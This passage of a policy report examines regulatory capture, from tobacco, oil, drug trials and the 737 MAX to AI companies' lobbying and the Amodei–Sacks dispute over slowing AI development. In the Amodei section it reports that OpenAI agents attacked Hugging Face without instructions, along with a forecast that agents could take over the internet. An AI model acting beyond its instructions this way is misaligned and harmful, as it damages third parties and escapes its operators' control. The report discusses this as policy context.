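Tobacco regulation came slowly. Cigarette packets carried a mandatory warning soon after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the US Surgeon General Shocked Americans by Announcing That Smoking Kills*. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not gain authority over tobacco products until June 2009, according to its *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* page. That was 55 years after the Frank Statement. In the meantime, the industry promoted voluntary agreements. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025), a 1989 strategy document from a large British company shows that tobacco firms knew these agreements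 did not work and used them to avoid binding rules and stay on good terms with governments.

Lawsuits did most to expose the deception. A settlement in 1998 dissolved three of the tobacco industry's research bodies, and a judgment in 2006 barred companies from recreating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. One manufacturer, Liggett, had already admitted that smoking causes cancer and helped the states that were suing the others. The lawsuits also made millions of internal documents public. The European Environment Agency points out that outsiders don't have comparable access to most other industries' documents, so nobody can say whether tobacco companies were unusually dishonest.

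### "Sound science" and the standard of proof

By the 1990s the argument had moved on to the dangers of secondhand smoke. According to *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001), Philip Morris began a campaign in 1993 against a US Environmental Protection Agency report on the subject. The company helped form the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which looked like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers, and it recruited other industries to hide its own role.

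In Europe, the tobacco industry promoted a set of standards called "Good Epidemiology Practices". According to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001), the industry's version would have disregarded health risks below a minimum size, which was set higher than the risk scientists had found for secondhand smoke. For example, if 10,000 in every million people get a disease and an exposure raises that risk by a quarter, it causes 2,500 extra cases for every million people exposed. A rule that recognised only a doubling of risk would disregard all of them.

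Philip Morris backed its threshold because of the finding it would exclude. Caution about small increases in risk is defensible, because chance or hidden differences between groups can easily produce them, but a good study can often deal with those problems.

Casper and colleagues see the same "deny and delay" pattern in the history of acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, later called a demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Hiscott (2025) applies his words to AI in *Smokescreen*, but innocent people ask for proof too. The tobacco companies were wrong to demand more evidence because there was already plenty, and an official can find that out only by looking at the evidence.

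Governments also set standards for science, and recent American administrations have done so with opposite aims. A 2021 Biden administration memorandum committed federal agencies to "evidence-based decisions guided by the best available science and data". In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew it and issued an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which directs agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that the two administrations disagreed sharply about regulation but agreed that policy should rest on evidence.

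Both phrases sound reasonable, but they can lead to different decisions. An agency can act on the "best available" evidence even though it may be poor. A strict demand for reproducible results could stop the agency from acting, because nobody can repeat a disaster and epidemiologists often cannot publish patients' records. The same demand could also count against AI developers, because outsiders often cannot repeat their tests without access to the model. An official who applied it only to warnings, or only to reassurances, would be using it selectively, as Philip Morris did.

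A shared standard would also leave people free to choose their evidence. Tran and colleagues point to research on congressional committees and think tanks, which found that only 5% of the papers these groups cited were cited by both parties' sides.

### Fossil fuels

Exxon's scientists began to study the warming effect of carbon dioxide in the late 1970s. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the projections that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, and the average projected warming was about 0.2°C per decade. In public, the company stressed doubt. In 2000, for example, ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science".

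ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public, but it expressed far more doubt in its advertising than its own scientists' work justified. The scientists' projections do look a little better in hindsight, since nobody in 1982 could know that they would come true.

Exxon never controlled the decisive evidence, however. Academic and government scientists published projections of similar quality, and Exxon's researchers published some of theirs. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but when journalists exposed many of the internal documents in 2015, the US Congress had still set no national limit on carbon emissions. The companies' secrecy can therefore explain only part of the delay. Cutting emissions was expensive, and the companies' public campaign gave politicians a reason to put it off. Better access to company data would have helped less here than with low-tar cigarettes.

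### Medicines

Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show in controlled trials that a new drug works before they can sell it. Congress passed the law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Companies still design, pay for and run most of the trials of their own drugs, but they must give the results to the FDA, whose staff can reanalyse the data.

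A 2008 study by Erick Turner and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* shows why that access matters. The FDA had records of 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 of them positive. Journals had published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36, journals had published 3 as negative and 11 in a form that made them look positive, and had not published the remaining 22. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

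The best measurement of how sponsorship affects results is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and colleagues published in 2017. They combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies with other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Lundh and colleagues report risk ratios, which divide the share of sponsored studies with a given feature by the share of other studies with that feature. If 50 in every 100 independent studies favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies do.

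| Feature of the studies | Risk ratio, sponsored against other | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

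Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The confidence interval for harms runs from well below 1 to nearly 3, which is too wide to show whether company studies find fewer harms. TranspariMED (2017) nevertheless summarised the review as showing that they do, so critics of industry can also claim more than their evidence supports.

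The sponsored studies did better than the others on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives the drug, and no worse on random assignment or follow-up. They can still favour the sponsor, because the sponsor chooses the question. A company that wants its painkiller to look good can test it against half the usual dose of a rival. Even if the company assigns patients at random, blinds everyone and reports every result truthfully, doctors will learn nothing about how the drug compares with the rival at full strength. Standard checks for bias establish whether a trial answered its question properly, but they may miss a problem with the question itself. A sponsor can also describe an ordinary result too favourably, which would be consistent with the poorer agreement between results and conclusions in sponsored studies.

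Part of the difference may come from good judgment about which drugs to test. Companies have reason to pay for large trials of drugs they already expect to work, and those trials should succeed more often. Lundh and colleagues think an industry bias exists beyond what the standard checks detect. They are probably right, though a comparison of published studies cannot show how much of the gap is bias and how much is good judgment.

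*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers more recent trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 364 of 409 industry-sponsored trials, or 89%. That figure is weak evidence of bias, since doctors naturally cite trials of treatments that work. The paper is more informative about openness. Researchers could obtain the full protocol, the plan for the trial, for 359 trials, but the data were openly available for only 5.

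### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration has long authorised Boeing employees to check on its behalf that parts of a design meet the safety rules. Commercial flying became extremely safe under this arrangement, which is much cheaper than having the government employ a second set of engineers.

The 737 MAX showed the weakness of relying on a manufacturer for evidence about its own product. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic", according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. Boeing still assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of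 its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had enough evidence to act before the second crash, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

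The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for twenty months. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, but still allowed the FAA to delegate work to them.

### Industry ties in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla wanted to know whether technology companies had gained the kind of influence over academics that tobacco companies once had. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could establish the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies.

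Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 out of 33 (58%) had received direct funding. Counting past jobs, internships and graduate funding as well raised this to 32 out of 33 (97%). Hiscott repeats the 97% without mentioning that Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify another 16 ethics researchers. With those included, the proven share is 32 out of 49 (65%), which is still high. The ethics researchers were also no more likely to have had direct funding than AI professors in general (48 out of 83, or 58%), so the figures do not suggest that companies singled out their potential critics.

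These numbers count ties and do not measure bias. An internship fifteen years ago counts as much as a current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money influences researchers whatever anyone intends, and they do not accuse the companies of a plan. They admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, which is a good reason to judge the data separately from the comparison. They also cite some more direct evidence of influence, including leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone". They note that Google itself has used their argument, dismissing a critic's research because Oracle, a Google rival, funded the critic.

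Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 27.65% of papers on language processing had at least one author from industry, and that the share passed one in three in 2024. They count every such paper as a conflict of interest, which seems too broad, since a Google employee who improves a translation method isn't misleading a regulator. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded papers are growing in number and influence and increasingly cite one another. This could mean companies are steering the field or just funding similar projects.

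None of these studies compares the results of sponsored and independent AI research, as Cochrane did for medicine. That comparison would be harder for AI. Most clinical trial reports declare their funding, and trials of the same type of drug are often similar enough to combine, whereas AI researchers test different models with different methods. There is strong evidence that companies are deeply involved in AI research, but the evidence that company involvement distorts findings comes mostly from other industries.

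### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The most obvious difference from tobacco is that several AI developers publicise the dangers of their product, whereas tobacco companies denied the dangers of theirs. Hiscott acknowledges this and mentions a cynical explanation, that company leaders stress the risks to present themselves to governments as the only people able to manage them. Even if that is true, officials are in a better position than they were with tobacco, because they know from developers' warnings where to look.

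Cigarette makers agreed in 1953 not to compete on safety, and they jointly denied the harm until Liggett broke away. AI developers have no known pact like this, and some advertise their safety work to customers. Scientists had also established by the late 1950s that cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, but no comparable finding exists for the catastrophes people fear from AI. Someone who calls the evidence on AI incomplete today may therefore be right.

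But a company can be open about the risks of a technology while keeping secrets about its own product. Boeing never denied that aircraft can crash, but it kept quiet about one piece of software in one model. That kind of secrecy is a more realistic worry about AI developers than a tobacco-style conspiracy.

The makers of low-tar cigarettes, new medicines and the 737 MAX had the decisive data first and largely controlled who else saw them. AI developers are in the same position with their unreleased models and internal test results. The law compels drug companies to hand over unfavourable trials along with the good ones, but American regulators have no general right to demand unfavourable results from AI developers. The 737 MAX case suggests that such a right would not be enough, because the FAA could have demanded Boeing's data at any time but had left much of the checking to Boeing.

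## What is regulatory capture, and how can it be recognised?

The American economist George Stigler, whose work made the idea of regulatory capture famous, thought that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Many people associate the phrase with nearly the opposite problem, an agency that is too lenient with a company, as the FAA was with Boeing.

### Rules that companies want

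Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry could ask for a subsidy instead, but a subsidy attracts new companies that want a share, while a rule can keep them out. At the time, the United States limited oil imports, which Stigler estimated cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. He thought refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive if they had not had to share it with every newcomer. Airlines and banks were also protected from new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board had allowed no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938, and the agency that insured bank deposits had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60%.

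Voters have little reason to campaign against such rules. The oil limits, for example, cost each of about 200 million Americans only $25 a year, while a large refiner could gain millions. Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that a small group of producers can organise more easily than a whole country of consumers (ProMarket, 2021).

Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and the railways wanted them low because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Stigler found that states set higher limits for four-wheel trucks where the average rail journey was longer and trucks were therefore less of a threat. Each extra 100 miles in the average journey was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. Limits were also higher where farmers had more trucks and where the roads were better. Together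 these three factors accounted for half of the variation in limits between states.

This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Part of the pattern reflects the public interest, because good roads can bear heavier trucks. States with long rail journeys may also have been large and thinly populated, with their own reasons to allow heavy loads. Stigler had better evidence from Texas and Louisiana, where trucks that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds of cargo, but trucks that served two or more, and so competed with trains, could carry only 7,000. Road damage doesn't explain the difference, because a truck does no more damage by stopping at a second station.

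Economists have since softened Stigler's claim. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman points out that a rule can make people safer on balance and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford the trials the FDA requires much more easily than small ones can, and many smaller American banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. A safety rule that is harder on small companies is worth looking into, but it isn't necessarily bad.

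### Capture that weakens rules

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Scholars now use the phrase more broadly than his theory would suggest. It can cover a company that gets a rule weakened, persuades an agency not to enforce it, or prevents it from being written. In arguments about AI, however, most people still mean Stigler's version, according to a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Two people can therefore both accuse a developer of capture even if one thinks the rules are too strict and the other thinks they are too weak.

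Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that caused it.

Influence alone is not regulatory capture. Suppose a developer tells an agency that a proposed safety test gives wrong results, and the agency corrects the test. The company has changed the policy, possibly to its own advantage, but the public also benefits. For this reason, Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable, especially in AI, where companies have much of the expertise.

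A bad outcome alone does not prove capture either, because governments can make mistakes without industry influence. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described how Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements. The expert said technology companies had been able to break some old rules for as long as ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. This regulatory failure was capture only if the companies helped cause the enforcers' ignorance or incapacity.

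### What would prove capture?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks scholars have often alleged capture on rather weak evidence. He argues that anyone alleging capture must first say what the public interest requires, clearly enough for others to dispute it. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they must show that the industry deliberately pursued this change, and that its efforts were effective enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

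A rule does not meet this standard just because it matches a company's wishes. The company may have caused the rule, but it may also have endorsed a popular rule that was coming anyway, or the rule may benefit both the company and the public. Anthropic backed SB 53, California's disclosure law, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a large company might selfishly back a law requiring what it already does, because its competitors would have to spend money to catch up. But Casper and colleagues, who are wary of industry influence, also wanted developers to assess risks and report incidents. Anthropic's support is therefore weak evidence about whether the law was captured.

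Legislators dropped yearly outside audits from SB 53, and that decision would be a better place to look for capture. An investigator could find out who argued against the audits, what legislators heard in private and whether it changed their minds. The investigator would still have to show that the audits would have been worth their cost.

Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a review of a 2014 book that Carpenter edited with David Moss, calls capture "a rather undisciplined political idea". Carpenter's standard helps correct this, but most information about industry influence is private, so real capture may often go unproved. A government therefore shouldn't need proof of capture before it makes officials disclose their meetings with companies. Carpenter, in *Challenges in Measuring Regulatory Capture*, regards capture as "neither inevitable nor a death trap for agencies", so such precautions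 can work.

### How companies influence officials

The most familiar route is personal engagement, in which company representatives meet officials in private, invite them to dinners and speak at hearings. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Companies can also obstruct a process, for instance by slowing a committee that writes technical standards.

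Companies can offer incentives too, such as campaign donations or the prospect of a job. The movement of people between government and industry is called the revolving door. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The usual remedy is to restrict what officials may do after they leave government, but that can make it harder for governments to hire people who understand AI.

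In information capture, a company influences policy by shaping what officials know. It can set the agenda by influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem normal. Interviewees gave the example of Anthropic's published safety policy, which offered legislators a ready-made model for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful. A company can also withhold unfavourable facts or share only its best examples.

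The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described a different problem, in which officials receive too much information. American agencies must generally consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may overturn the rule if they ignore an important one. This gives companies a reason to send a lot of technical material. If two analysts can each read 50 pages a day, a 10,000-page submission will take 100 working days. Campaign groups with small staffs may give up, and the final rule gets less scrutiny even if everything the companies sent is accurate. Disclosure laws could have the same effect if they produce long reports for agencies with few people to read them.

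Cultural capture is harder to see because nobody needs to bribe or mislead anyone. James Kwak, another legal scholar, studied it in American finance as it was before the 2008 crisis. Regulators may identify with the people they regulate, belong to the same social circles or defer to them because of their status. They can then favour the industry while sincerely believing they are serving the public. One interviewee said that opponents of AI regulation present the engineers who build models as the people who know there is nothing to fear. Some of those engineers have real expertise, so it is difficult for an official to tell justified respect from undue deference.

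Companies can also influence the people whom officials listen to, including academics, journalists and auditors. They can do this without changing anyone's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies support researchers who already agree with them. If a company funds ten academics who sincerely oppose a rule and nobody funds the ten who favour it, officials will hear more from the opponents.

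### What experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, and most were American. None worked for a company developing general-purpose models at the time. The table shows in how many interviews experts considered each route important.

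| Route | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold some facts and publicise others | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
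| Media capture | Sponsor coverage or cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, hospitality or prestige | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |

These figures show what worried the experts, not how well each route works. The interviewer showed the experts a list of routes before asking which mattered most, so they may have mentioned some they would not otherwise have thought of. Overload may have scored low because there were few AI rules to comment on in early 2024. Excluding developers' employees kept them from defending their own companies, but it also left out the people who knew most about what those companies wanted.

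Most interviewees were more afraid of weak rules, or none, than of excessive ones. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies and attempts to narrow the EU's definition of an advanced model. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it applied to AI. One said that developers had no position to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason is weaker now, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public by September 2026. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model already cost a billion dollars. This is a better argument, though it does not cover smaller companies that adapt models trained by others.

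Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many were concerned about the level of industry influence. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, the interviewees named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. These differences would have made it hard for them to agree on whether capture had occurred, even if they had agreed on every fact about the lobbying. For example, if a rule delays new models by three months, someone who cares most about innovation may think it goes against the public interest, while someone who cares most about safety may want a longer delay.

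### Amodei, Sacks and the slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which was speeding up progress. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without instructions to do so. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

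Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

David Sacks replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. Sacks chairs the US President's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, but objected to their asking for an antitrust exemption and a government approval process in return. He said they would earn goodwill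 if they slowed down anyway, and that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

That accusation was conditional, but in October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic outright of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). The law professor Gregory Dickinson makes a more general argument for the same suspicion in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that laws written for a new technology tend to entrench large companies, and that courts can usually deal with the harm under existing law. Sacks likewise prefers to rely on product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them.

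By early December, Amodei's proposal had not led to capture under the two-part definition, because Congress had not enacted it. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had rejected a slowdown. At most, Sacks could be right that Anthropic was attempting capture, which depends on whether the proposed rules would harm the public.

**Who would bear the costs?** Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Stigler would have noticed that phrase, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly save the expense of keeping up with each other, as a cartel does. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, so coordination could also be necessary for safety. Sacks told the two companies to "agree not to build"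 superintelligence, but such an agreement between competitors might be illegal without the antitrust exemption he opposes.

Anthropic has since postponed training its next advanced model by at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It also plans to test a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The delay suggests that Amodei is sincere, because it slows his own company's work, but people can sincerely propose rules that harm the public.

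*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. InfoCom reports that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the new rules. This answers Sacks's complaint that an approval process would replace product liability.

**Would small companies escape the rules?** The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. But a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would exempt most other companies. According to The Decoder, it would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

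If the required tests cost $10 million, a start-up would be exempt, but a company just above the thresholds, with $500 million in revenue, would pay 2% of its revenue, compared with 0.1% for a company with $10 billion. The thresholds protect start-ups but leave a heavier burden on a mid-sized company trying to catch up with Anthropic. They could also change, because Anthropic wants to review them every year and eventually replace the computing power threshold with one based on what models can do.

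Exemptions like these are not unusual. Stigler found that small oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest received 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Anyone alleging capture would need to check which firms are just above the threshold as well as which are below it.

**Would open-weight rivals lose?** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Anthropic's framework would let an agency withdraw a dangerous model, but a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A large company that releases open-weight models might therefore have to stop, which would benefit companies like Anthropic that keep their models private. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to chips and data centres, and several Chinese developers release open-weight models.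 The American Conservative has a reasonable point about this commercial benefit. But the inability to recall copies could also justify stricter rules, because a dangerous model is a bigger threat when its developer cannot switch it off.

Most of the dispute depends on whether the danger is real. If Amodei is right about what AI agents will soon be able to do, the rules could be justified even if they also help Anthropic. If he is badly wrong, the same rules could protect large companies while harming the public. The attack on Hugging Face happened, but the forecast about the whole internet is a worry rather than a test result. Sacks has called some of the dangers legitimate concerns and admits that he does not see what the companies see in their laboratories. Neither side can settle the accusation of capture until people outside the companies can check evidence about unreleased models.

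Anthropic has also faced the opposite accusation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objected that a leaked draft bill from the company would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. In November Amodei said that states should be free to set stricter rules than federal ones, according to InfoCom. Some outside researchers still find his position too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for a pause in AI research and an international agreement. Each accusation would need its own proof, but the two are compatible, since a company could want rules strict enough to burden its rivals but too weak to restrict its own plans.

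The people making these accusations also have interests. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had submitted a draft filing for a share sale when Amodei's first essay appeared. Sacks has worked as a venture capitalist and advises a president who opposes a slowdown. China's state-run Global Times, which Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" to hold back Chinese AI. In 2024, Wei and colleagues listed the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the head of Hugging Face among those whose talk of capture seemed to serve their own interests. They also cite L. Adler's study of Boston's ride-for-hire industry, where the accusation of regulatory capture helped to legitimise deregulation.

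## By what routes do AI companies influence policy, and how well has this been measured?

Researchers know much more about how AI companies try to influence policy than about whether they succeed. Anyone can read lobbying reports, public comments and hearing transcripts, and several recent studies count what is in them, but showing that a company's efforts changed a law is much harder.

### A catalogue of 27 routes

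*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories, more routes than Wei and colleagues listed. Seven experts developed the list in weekly meetings over ten months, where they discussed news reports about AI regulation. They also drew on earlier research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
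|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying; private meetings; political donations; economic threats against a government |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move to companies they regulated, or who own part of one |
| Market influence | 4 | Companies that set technical standards among themselves, or recruit small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading existing laws; moving work to countries with weaker laws; punishing whistleblowers |
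| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research; advertising campaigns; playing down risks; officials who repeat industry arguments |

The team then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms. They drew 25 at random from a set the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances in 89 of the articles. The most common categories were influence on public debate and elusion of law. Elusion of law mostly meant alleged breaches or doubtful readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

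The most frequent argument for the industry's position, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about "red tape" appeared in 15%, and appeals to competitiveness in 12%. Other articles included warnings that a country would fall behind its rivals.

The total of 249 is less reliable than it looks. Two people first read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label that one of them thought the evidence did not support. For example, one reader had counted a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, until the team decided that this label covered only explicit threats. Such discussions correct mistakes, but two other readers might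 well have reached a different total.

The results also depend heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. The experts had deliberately collected articles about regulation and industry narratives, whereas a news agency has little reason to report a routine meeting between a lobbyist and an official. Neither lobbying figure measures how much lobbying takes place. The Reuters search may also have exaggerated the share of lawbreaking, because it kept only headlines with words such as "antitrust", "Google" or "Musk", which often appear in reports of court cases.

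A more basic problem is that finding a mechanism does not establish capture, which also requires a policy outcome against the public interest. The researchers count an executive's claim that a rule would slow innovation as a justification for capture, even though the claim may be true. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law without influencing lawmakers.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Yet they conclude that their findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that news reports often describe conduct through which capture could happen. The list of mechanisms is probably more useful than the count, because investigators can use it to decide where to look.

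### Lobbying

Lobbying rarely appears in the Reuters sample, but it appears constantly in official records because American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Between July and September 2026, the chip company Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

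The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' lobbying total at $7.5 million, but the figures in their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the one in the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't obviously explain why the watchdog's total is higher than the sum of the filings, so the lower figure seems safer.

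OpenAI and Anthropic are still catching up with older technology companies in lobbying spending. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, while OpenAI first spent more than $1 million in a quarter only this year, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six companies in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

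These sums are tiny for companies of this size. Nvidia was worth about $6 trillion in October 2026 and had spent $6.04 million on lobbying since January, about a millionth of its value. It could spend ten times as much with no noticeable effect on its finances, and a company whose chief executive can call the president may need few lobbyists, so its lobbying budget is a poor measure of how much influence it has or wants.

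The filings also show which topics companies discussed. OpenAI listed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a topic does not show whether the company supported or opposed a particular provision. The spending also does not show that any public decision changed.

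Anthropic has publicly asked for mandatory testing, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. But outsiders cannot tell from the filings whether Anthropic asked for the same thing in private.

Companies also lobby more when governments threaten to regulate them. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that federal rules on the release of new models were among the industry's main concerns in July. In June, the government had moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity. If lobbying and regulation rise in the same year, the threat of regulation may have caused the lobbying, but a researcher who compared only the yearly totals could conclude that lobbying produces stricter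 rules.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that AI companies' lobbying was as much about winning government support for AI as about deterring regulation. A study that looked only at safety laws would miss any success in winning that support.

### Elections

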